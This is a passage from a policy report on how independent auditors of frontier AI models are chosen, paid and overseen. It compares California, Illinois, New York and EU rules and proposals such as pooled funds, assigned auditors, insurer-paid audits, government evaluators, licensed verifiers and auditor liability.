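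Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's rules, including the ethics code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Technology trade groups that opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 had asked for auditors with professional standards and legal accountability. They called the existing AI audit industry "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Accountants have long experience with independence rules, but the AICPA writes their ethics code, and its members sell audits.

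The second law (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, sponsored the bill. The state must publish its criteria by January 2028. No company has to hire an IVO to develop or sell AI.

An IVO may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but it must have no "operational or management dependence" on that company. The state must also consider whether the IVO keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgment. The law doesn't mention financial dependence as such, though the agency could limit it when it writes the criteria. IVOs must report to the state each year on any changes in their funding that bear on their independence.

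The working groups that advise the agency must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Including several companies makes it harder for one to write criteria that suit only itself, but all of them could benefit from lenient auditors.

SB 813 also gives developers less to gain from finding a lenient certifier than early drafts did. One draft would have given developers a defence against lawsuits if a state-approved body had certified their model. A later draft replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, a court can treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive.

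Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said evaluators worry about losing access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she quoted them as saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Neither California law gives evaluators a right to return.

Newsom also assembled a group of experts to recommend whether California should require the leading developers to host embedded evaluators, and whether it should define what counts as an adequate AI audit. The group was due to report in November 2026, but it is unclear whether it has, or what it recommended. Any new audit requirement would still need legislation.

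### How New York and other states dropped their audits

An early draft of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required a yearly independent audit, a review of the developer's internal controls and a certification signed by the lead auditor. According to *AI Audits*, the next draft removed all three requirements and relied on developers to publish their safety plans and keep records of their tests. Illinois later adopted the three requirements.

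In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine treats the Illinois, New York and California laws as sharing one template, with the audit as one of the main differences. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit in the other two states. A developer can mention an outside evaluator in its New York documents but doesn't have to hire one.

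In September 2025, California removed an audit requirement from SB 53, its frontier safety law. The requirement would not have started until 2030. The legislature also removed audits from a law on companion chatbots and a bill on bias in health care AI. *AI Audits* suggests that sponsors gave up audits to make their bills easier to pass.

Another argument against compulsory audits is that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law requires it, as Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio. Bauer-Kahan argued that strong legal requirements can prevent tests that companies run merely to reassure the public. The Gujarat trial partly supports both views, because compulsory audits there were often false until researchers changed the auditors' incentives.

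### The European Code, and what happens when nobody qualifies

The EU's AI Act requires outside certifiers, called notified bodies, for some high-risk uses of AI. The same kind of organisation approved the PIP breast implants. The act doesn't require an outside audit of general-purpose models, but developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks.

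The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that gives developers a recognised way to show they comply. According to *AI Audits*, the early signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Signatories to the Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been evaluated this way. It can also go ahead without one if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds no qualified evaluator. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable, and explain in its report to the AI Office why no outsider took part.

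This second exception is realistic, since only a few hundred people do this work full time. It's also easy to abuse, because the developer largely decides what access to offer and how much to pay. It could make an offer that no good evaluator would accept, then report that its search had failed. The AI Office would notice only if it looked at the terms of the offer.

The EU has a stronger fallback than Illinois. If the AI Office doubts a developer's account, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The possible fines are also much larger. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million for breaking the AI Act, although ignoring the voluntary Code isn't itself a violation.

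### The Frontier Act and the White House Accord

The Frontier Act, a House bill that would license AI auditors, would also write testing requirements into federal law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, supports it, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote in September 2026, Jefferson Public Radio reported. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

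In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a more detailed discussion draft on federal licensing, the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would write the conflict-of-interest rules, review audit results and suspend IVOs that broke the rules, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers would still hire the IVOs themselves, and it is unclear how the draft would treat a large client because nobody has written the conflict-of-interest rules.

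The Illinois act lets developers comply with a federal regime instead of the state audit, but only if that regime requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to AP, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump described the voluntary accord as "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A company could appoint a business partner as its auditor, or appoint no auditor, without breaking any law.

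### Two voluntary standards and who wrote them

The Illinois act directs auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Few of these exist for AI, so voluntary standards could determine what the law means in practice.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Several of the forum's founding members, including METR, evaluate developers' models themselves. METR doesn't charge developers, but a standard that developers respect could still help it get the access it wants.

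AEF-1 asks developers to give outsiders better access, so its authors' interests mostly match the public's. The two are more likely to differ over how strictly the standard treats evaluators' own funding.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers organisations that certify companies' AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures for controlling AI risks. It adds AI-specific requirements to an older standard for certifiers of all kinds. The older standard bars certifiers from selling advice on the systems they certify and requires them to show that financial pressure doesn't compromise their impartiality. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers, which provides some outside supervision, unlike in Illinois. A certificate shows that a company has suitable procedures but doesn't establish that a particular model is safe.

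A joint committee of two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, wrote ISO/IEC 42006. Neither organisation sells certificates, but some of the national standards bodies that send experts to the committee do. Britain's BSI, for example, certifies companies' AI management systems. Like the evaluators behind AEF-1, these bodies have a stake in the rules they help to write.

### An auditor with one very large client

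The table applies each text to the auditor that earns 40% of its income from one developer, assuming all of that 40% is ordinary audit fees.

| Text | Would it stop the third contract? | Would it require disclosure of the 40%? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably not | Not clearly; the report covers staff conflicts and the auditor's procedures |
| California AB 1405 | Possibly, if the agency finds that independence is impaired | No |
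| AB 1405, for an accountant | Only if safeguards can't reduce the threat enough | Not to the public |
| California SB 813 | Probably not, unless the new criteria limit dependence | Partly; the IVO reports relevant changes in funding to the state |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Not automatically; the evaluator must be independent | Not specifically |
| Frontier Act | Not while it is only a bill | Not while it is only a bill |
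| White House Accord | No | No |
| AEF-1 | Not by law | An evaluator reporting honestly on its independence should mention it |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Only if the certifier can't show that it is still impartial | Not to the public |

AB 1405 is the hardest to interpret. Under it, pay for the audit is not "by itself" a prohibited interest, and the auditor would argue that this covers pay of any size. A critic could answer that the auditor might not survive losing 40% of its income, and that its interest in surviving is different from its interest in being paid. The agency can adopt further independence standards, so it could settle the question by setting a percentage.

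The rules for accountants are clearer on this point. The AICPA code lists excessive reliance on revenue from a single client as a threat to independence. It sets no fixed limit, but an accounting firm that earned 40% of its revenue from one client would have to take the problem seriously, while other registered auditors could claim that the law allows such reliance.

The international ethics code for accountants goes further for audits of listed companies. If one client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm must disclose this and have an outside accountant review its work. After five years it must give up the client. Under a similar rule, the AI auditor could sign its third contract, but the public would know about the 40% and an outside reviewer would check the report.

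These laws and standards focus more on an auditor's financial ties to a developer than on how long the auditor has worked for it. None of the state laws requires a developer to change auditors. Certifiers normally return each year during a three-year certificate, so a third visit by the same certifier would be routine under ISO/IEC 42006.

Some of the answers depend on the source of the auditor's income. On McDermott's reading, the Illinois act would bar the contract if half of the developer's payments were for consulting. If the auditor had helped design the safety controls, it could not audit them under AB 1405. Both the Illinois act and SB 813 would prohibit the developer from offering a bonus for a favourable report.

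It may be normal for an AI auditor to get about 40% of its income from one client. If Illinois's law led seven developers to spend $1 million each on audits, and three specialist auditors with no other income shared the work equally, each auditor would earn about $2.3 million. Each developer would then provide about 43% of its auditor's income.

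## Proposals to change who appoints, pays and oversees auditors

When Anthropic appointed Accenture as its evaluator in September 2026, it said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", as AFP reported. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that neither source exists yet, and that Accenture already runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

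Changing who pays an auditor doesn't change who chooses it or who sees its report. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asks governments and industry to make sure evaluators have enough money and access, but developers would still engage the evaluators. A developer could then pick the most lenient evaluator at someone else's expense. Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to fund audits but don't yet recommend any, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

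### A pooled fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an assessor and replace each company's assessor after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel. The plan doesn't cover publication of the assessments, so a developer might still be able to keep an unfavourable report private.

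Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants governments to contribute to the fund as well, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Public money would make the fund less dependent on any one developer. It would also give some influence to governments that buy AI models and may want them quickly.

A pooled fund creates a new conflict if its contributors also govern it. They could influence audits without interfering in any particular one, for example by approving only tests that take two weeks or setting eligibility rules that exclude their harshest critics. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' own industry body, provide the first money by expanding its AI Safety Fund. When the companies announced that fund in 2023, it had a little over $10 million, partly from philanthropies, and they planned for it to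 rely on their existing teams instead of its own laboratory. Gizmodo's *Google, Microsoft Offer Measly $10 Million to Protect the World from AI* (2023) expressed doubt that many sceptics would sit on its advisory board.

The fund could keep contributors off its board and let them comment publicly on its rules, but a company could still influence the fund by threatening to stop paying. If the contributors spent $300 billion between them and one company accounted for $100 billion of that, the fund would lose a third of its income when that company left. A compulsory levy would remove this threat but would need legislation.

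### What a levy would cost

Suppose seven developers spend a combined $300 billion a year on AI data centres and equipment, and the levy pays for one audit of each at AI Assurance Level 2 (AAL-2). Brundage and colleagues estimate that such an audit costs $1 million or more, so assume $2 million to be cautious. Assume also that a second team rechecks part of each audit for $1 million and administration adds 10%.

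| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Seven audits at $2 million | $14 million |
| Seven rechecks at $1 million | $7 million |
| Administration at 10% | $2.1 million |
| Total | $23.1 million |

A levy of about 0.008% of capital spending would cover the cost of the audits. A developer that spent $100 billion would pay $7.7 million, and one that spent $19 billion would pay about $1.5 million. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a levy of 0.05%, which would raise $150 million, more than six times what the audits would cost.

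Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. At $400,000 per evaluator, including overheads, $150 million would pay for 375 people, about as many as now do this work at specialised non-profits and government institutes. The fund couldn't double the number of experts in a year just by offering to pay them.

Capital spending is also an awkward basis for a levy. Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from SpaceX, for example, so SpaceX would pay the levy on that capacity. Google would have to decide how much of a data centre that also serves its search engine counts as AI development. A levy on the computing power each developer uses, whether owned or rented, would be fairer, but someone would have to check the usage figures.

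### Assigned auditors and the rating assignment board

A regulator could also assign auditors to developers without changing who pays. The Gujarat trial combined random assignment with payment from a central pool. The United States came close to assigning credit-rating agencies after the 2008 financial crisis.

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, that would have stopped banks from choosing which credit rating agency first rated their structured securities, such as the bundles of mortgages whose ratings had failed. A bank would have applied for the first rating to a new board overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator. The board would have picked an agency from a list of qualified ones by lottery, rotation or another method that gave the bank no say. The bank would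 still have paid the agency. It could also have bought more ratings from agencies of its choice, but investors would have seen at least one from an agency the bank hadn't chosen. Investors would have held most of the seats on the board, which would have reviewed the agencies' accuracy every year.

House and Senate negotiators then replaced the proposed board with a study when they reconciled their bills. The final law required the SEC to set up an assignment system after the study, but allowed it to choose an alternative. The SEC's December 2012 report did not endorse the board. The SEC held a public discussion in May 2013 but never created the board. In 2014 it adopted other rules, including a ban on letting sales considerations influence ratings.

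Critics of the board argued that agencies would stop improving their methods if they received work anyway, and that investors would treat an assigned rating as a government endorsement. The board would also have struggled to measure accuracy, because highly rated securities rarely default in normal years. Nobody tried assignment, so it is unclear whether these problems would have made it fail. The law's main weakness was probably that it let the SEC do nothing for years, until the crisis no longer dominated politics.

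Assigning AI auditors would be simpler in one way, because there are about seven leading developers instead of thousands of securities. But a pure lottery could assign a specialist in biological weapons to examine a company's cybersecurity. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing auditors from a pool based on their expertise. A regulator could combine the two methods by drawing lots among the auditors qualified for a particular question.

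Developers would probably ask for a veto over auditors to protect their secrets. Even one veto matters when there are few auditors. If three are qualified and one is lenient, a lottery gives the developer a one-in-three chance of getting the lenient one. Vetoing one of the strict auditors raises that chance to one in two.

Assignment also moves the conflict to whoever makes the appointments. An auditor that wants more work has to please the regulator, which might prefer not to hear that a model it approved is dangerous. A lottery reduces this pressure, but the regulator still decides who enters it. The rating board would have included at least one issuer and one rating agency, so the regulated companies would have kept some influence over its decisions.

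### Payment by insurers

Insurance and inspection have a long history together. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, as Koivula and Tlaie recount. It grew into the network of inspection companies known as TÜV. (One of them, TÜV Rheinland, later certified the PIP breast implants.)

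An AI insurer would hire an auditor before covering a developer and recover the cost through the premium. The insurer would receive the report and use it to set the premium or refuse cover. According to The Decoder, Miles Brundage has also suggested that insurers covering businesses that depend on AI could demand audits of the models those businesses use. The developer then wouldn't be the insurer's customer, which would make the auditor more independent of the developer.

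Insurers have their own conflict of interest, because they have a financial stake only in the losses they insure. A boiler explosion usually damages one site, and an insurer can learn from hundreds of earlier explosions. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI risks could be global and affect many clients at once, which makes them much harder to insure. An insurer can protect itself by excluding catastrophes from the policy, but it would then have no financial reason to pay for tests for catastrophic risks.

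A developer could also choose an insurer that asks few questions. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from frontier developers, which would at least stop developers from going without insurance. Insurers also have little reason to publish their audits, because a detailed report would help competitors price cover for the same client. A law could require insurers to give safety findings to a regulator.

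### Government evaluators

Public bodies can run the tests themselves, without taking money from the developer. Stein and colleagues rate them as potentially the most independent auditors, with the best legal routes to secret information, but slow to adjust their staff and budgets. They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends special hiring powers and competitive pay, because the government would compete with developers for staff.

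A fellow's proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) would use laboratories that the government already funds. Under Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency (NSA) helps write secret tests of models' hacking abilities, and its director decides which models meet the threshold. Developers may be asked to give the government up to 30 days of early access to those models. The proposal criticises the NSA's combination of roles because no outside expert could catch a mistake.

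Under the fellow's plan, a federally funded research centre such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would run the tests:

1. The agencies write the secret standards.
2. A developer volunteers its model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a research centre.
3. The centre tests the model in a secure environment and reports that it exceeds the threshold, doesn't exceed it, or falls into an undetermined group.
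4. The NSA director reads the report and makes the final decision.

The plan would cost roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million each year after that. The centres' contracts with their government sponsors restrict outside work, so developers couldn't become their clients.

According to the plan, the centres would have no stake in the result. They would have none in the developer's income, but the Defense Department pays them and may want to use the model they audit. If military commanders were waiting for the model, a centre might hesitate to report a problem that would delay it. The government could also keep an inconvenient report secret, because the centre would send it to no one else.

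The government has other interests in the industry, including its stake in Intel and its cut of chip sales to China. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a public laboratory in the Commerce Department, which also issues chip export licences. If the laboratory found that models running on exported chips were more dangerous than expected, its findings would embarrass officials in its own department. A laboratory with its own budget and a legal right to publish would be safer from interference there than one that needed the commerce secretary's approval.

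A public body can also hand the testing to a company. In 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) chose Scale AI as an outside evaluator. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the two would design the tests together, Scale would run them, and developers could choose whether to share the results with the institute. A developer could therefore withhold a bad result. Scale's main business was selling training data to AI developers, and a few months after its selection, Meta agreed to buy 49% of the company. Any public appointment of an evaluator should end automatically if a developer buys a large stake in the evaluator.

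### Several auditors at once

The researchers who signed the September letter on independent evaluators also want several groups to have the same access as developers' own safety staff, Jefferson Public Radio reports. These groups could have different sources of funding. Anthropic pays Accenture, for example, but discussed having METR take part using METR's own funding. If both assessed the same claim, readers could see whether Accenture was more lenient, though a single comparison wouldn't prove that payment was the reason.

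Publication matters more than the number of auditors. If two auditors each have an independent 60% chance of finding a fault and both publish their reports, the fault stays hidden only when both miss it, which happens 16% of the time. If the developer can choose which report to publish, the fault stays hidden whenever either auditor misses it, which happens 64% of the time. That is worse than having one auditor who always publishes, who would miss the fault 40% of the time.

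Auditors who work side by side can also have conflicts of interest involving each other. Two small organisations that hope to share future contracts may avoid contradicting each other in public, while two rivals may exaggerate the faults that the other missed. Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. They could do this more honestly if each reached its conclusions before seeing the other's.

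### A body that inspects auditors

Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of listed companies. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published studies of how good the audits are.

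Under this plan, developers could keep choosing and paying their auditors, but a lenient auditor would risk losing all its clients if an inspector caught it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) gets most of its money from compulsory fees on listed companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its board and approves its budget. An equivalent body for AI audits could also use a small levy.

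The inspector would need to see the evidence behind each audit, which may be hard to arrange. Transluce works on OpenAI's devices in OpenAI's offices, so much of its evidence stays with OpenAI. The inspector would need OpenAI's permission to repeat the analysis, unless the law or the original contract guaranteed access.

The inspection body's staff would also come from the small group of people who already do audits. An inspector who used to work at METR might have to judge former colleagues, and one who hoped to join Apollo might be lenient with it. The body would also face political opposition. In 2025 House Republicans tried to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC. If the inspection body's leaders feared abolition, they might hesitate to discipline an auditor that powerful companies like.

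### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023 that governments create a market for regulation. The government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. It would then license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of them. Each private regulator could invent its own method, and a company could switch to a regulator with a better or cheaper one. The government would supervise the private regulators and take away the licences of those that failed.

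The argument for this plan is that AI changes too quickly for a legislature to write detailed rules, and that the government can't hire enough experts to keep up. A private regulator could change its tests in a week and pay technical staff what they could earn at a developer. Clark works for Anthropic, which these regulators would oversee, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the proposal would also expose the company to penalties.

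Fathom's independent verification organisations (IVOs), which California's SB 813 adopted, are a similar idea. In the version Scholl describes, participation is voluntary and gives developers some protection from lawsuits. Scholl notes that Fathom's verifiers, unlike Hadfield and Clark's, could impose no meaningful penalty except dropping the client, which would also end the verifier's income from it.

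Fathom distinguishes an IVO's work from an audit of whether a developer kept its promises. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, it calls verification "an independent crash test" of the products. Testing products this way would fix a flaw in the Illinois law, under which a developer with a weak safety framework can pass an audit by following it. However, such tests need agreed methods, which don't yet exist for many AI risks.

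The certificate's value creates a new conflict of interest. If certification protects a developer from a $100 million lawsuit, the developer will pay a lot for it and may leave a verifier that refuses to certify it. The government may also be reluctant to punish a verifier. If it has licensed only three, revoking one licence would remove a third of the country's verification capacity and show that the government had chosen badly.

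### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

Scholl objects that licensed verifiers would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and cost. Official recognition didn't stop credit-rating agencies from competing to please banks before 2008.

People who buy buildings usually want strict fire safety because their own property could burn. Scholl thinks some buyers of AI would prefer a lightly checked model with more features, since much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. Customers therefore can't be relied on to punish a lenient verifier. He adds that assigning verifiers at random would prevent shopping for lenient ones but also remove the competition that was meant to produce better tests.

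Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, has argued that verifiers working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from political choices. Scholl doubts this too, pointing out that good evidence hasn't kept vaccines out of politics.

Supporters can reply that a market would attract people to the work. Fortune (2026) published an argument that the Frontier Act would turn verification into its own field, with engineers, auditors and eventually insurers, at a time when most of the experts work for the developers. This is a good answer to the shortage of experts, but it does little to answer Scholl, because a larger number of verifiers could compete even harder to be lenient.

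Verifiers could compete on accuracy instead of for developers' approval. The government could assign clients by lot but give more of them to verifiers whose past work was more accurate. For example, if three verifiers shared seven audits a year, each worth $1 million, the most accurate could get four, the next two and the last one. Moving from last place to first would then be worth $3 million a year. Each verifier would have a strong reason to invent better tests, and no developer could reward a lenient verifier.

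This reply works only if accuracy can be measured, either by planting faults or by having a second team repeat the checks. Where neither is possible, Scholl's objection still stands. The reply would also remove part of the original idea, which was to let developers choose the verifier whose methods suited them best.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Access | Expertise | Cost |
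|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund or levy | The fund | AI companies, perhaps with governments | The developer controls it unless the fund's rules or a law guarantee it | The fund can hire any qualified specialist | About $23 million a year in the levy example |
| Assigned auditors | A regulator or a lottery | The developer or a fund | A regulator could require it | A pure lottery may pick the wrong specialist | Normal audit fees plus a small board |
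| Insurer payment | The insurer | The insurer, through premiums | A condition of cover | Insurers have seen few large AI accidents | Audit fees plus the insurer's margin |
| Government evaluators | The government | Taxpayers or industry fees | Strongest where the law requires it | Hard to recruit on public pay | $20 million to $50 million a year for the research-centre plan, after the first year |
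| Several auditors | Can differ for each auditor | Can differ for each auditor | Works best if all have the same | Covers more fields but uses scarce people | Roughly double for two full audits |
| Inspection of auditors | The developer, from accredited auditors | The developer pays the auditor; a levy could pay the inspector | The inspector needs the auditor's evidence | Inspectors and auditors come from the same small group | Normal audit fees plus the inspections |
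| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | A condition of certification | Competition may attract new specialists | $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, plus the licensing agency |

A regulator could combine several of these proposals, for example by paying auditors from a levy, assigning them by lottery and having a separate body inspect them. The developer would then have little say over the auditor's income, but it could still hide evidence unless the auditor also had a legal right to see it.

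### Making auditors liable

Courts could also make an auditor pay when a model it approved causes harm. Under a negligence rule, the auditor pays only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. Some legal scholars have long wanted a modified form of strict liability for the "gatekeepers" of financial markets, such as auditors and rating agencies. They argue that reputation and negligence claims are too weak, and most of these scholars would cap the damages.

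Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, argues that this strict liability proposal fits AI badly. She contrasts finance, where an accountant can check a company's accounts against detailed rules, with AI, where the rules are still changing. An AI auditor may follow the best available method and still miss a danger that nobody knew how to test for, so strict liability would punish it for the immaturity of the field.

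The possible damages are also very large compared with the fees. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million and faces a 1% chance of being liable for $1 billion of damage the model later causes. Its expected liability is $10 million, so it would refuse the work or demand a much higher fee. Capping its liability at $5 million would reduce the expected amount to $50,000, which the auditor could add to its fee. But if another $100,000 of testing would halve the risk, the auditor would save only $25,000 by doing it. A cap low enough for a small auditor to survive may therefore be too low to make it test more thoroughly.

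Auditor liability can itself create a conflict of interest. An auditor might ask the developer to promise to cover any damages, and would then depend on the developer's money whenever it had missed something. Banning these promises would prevent this. An auditor might also write a report too vague for anyone to prove wrong. Requiring answers to specific questions would reduce that problem.

Langenbucher would instead require auditors to be accredited and independent before they start work, under a system modelled on the EU's notified bodies. The client would have a committee, similar to a company's audit committee, to help lawyers, engineers and managers understand the auditor's findings. The public would see the testing methods in aggregate and a short certificate or score for each client.

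The PIP case shows that accreditation doesn't ensure a certifier checks the right things. A short score also leaves out the reasoning another expert would need to challenge it, as a top credit rating did. Some liability for negligence would still be useful alongside her plan, particularly for an auditor that skipped a test it claimed to have run. A court can determine whether the test was run without deciding how dangerous the model was.
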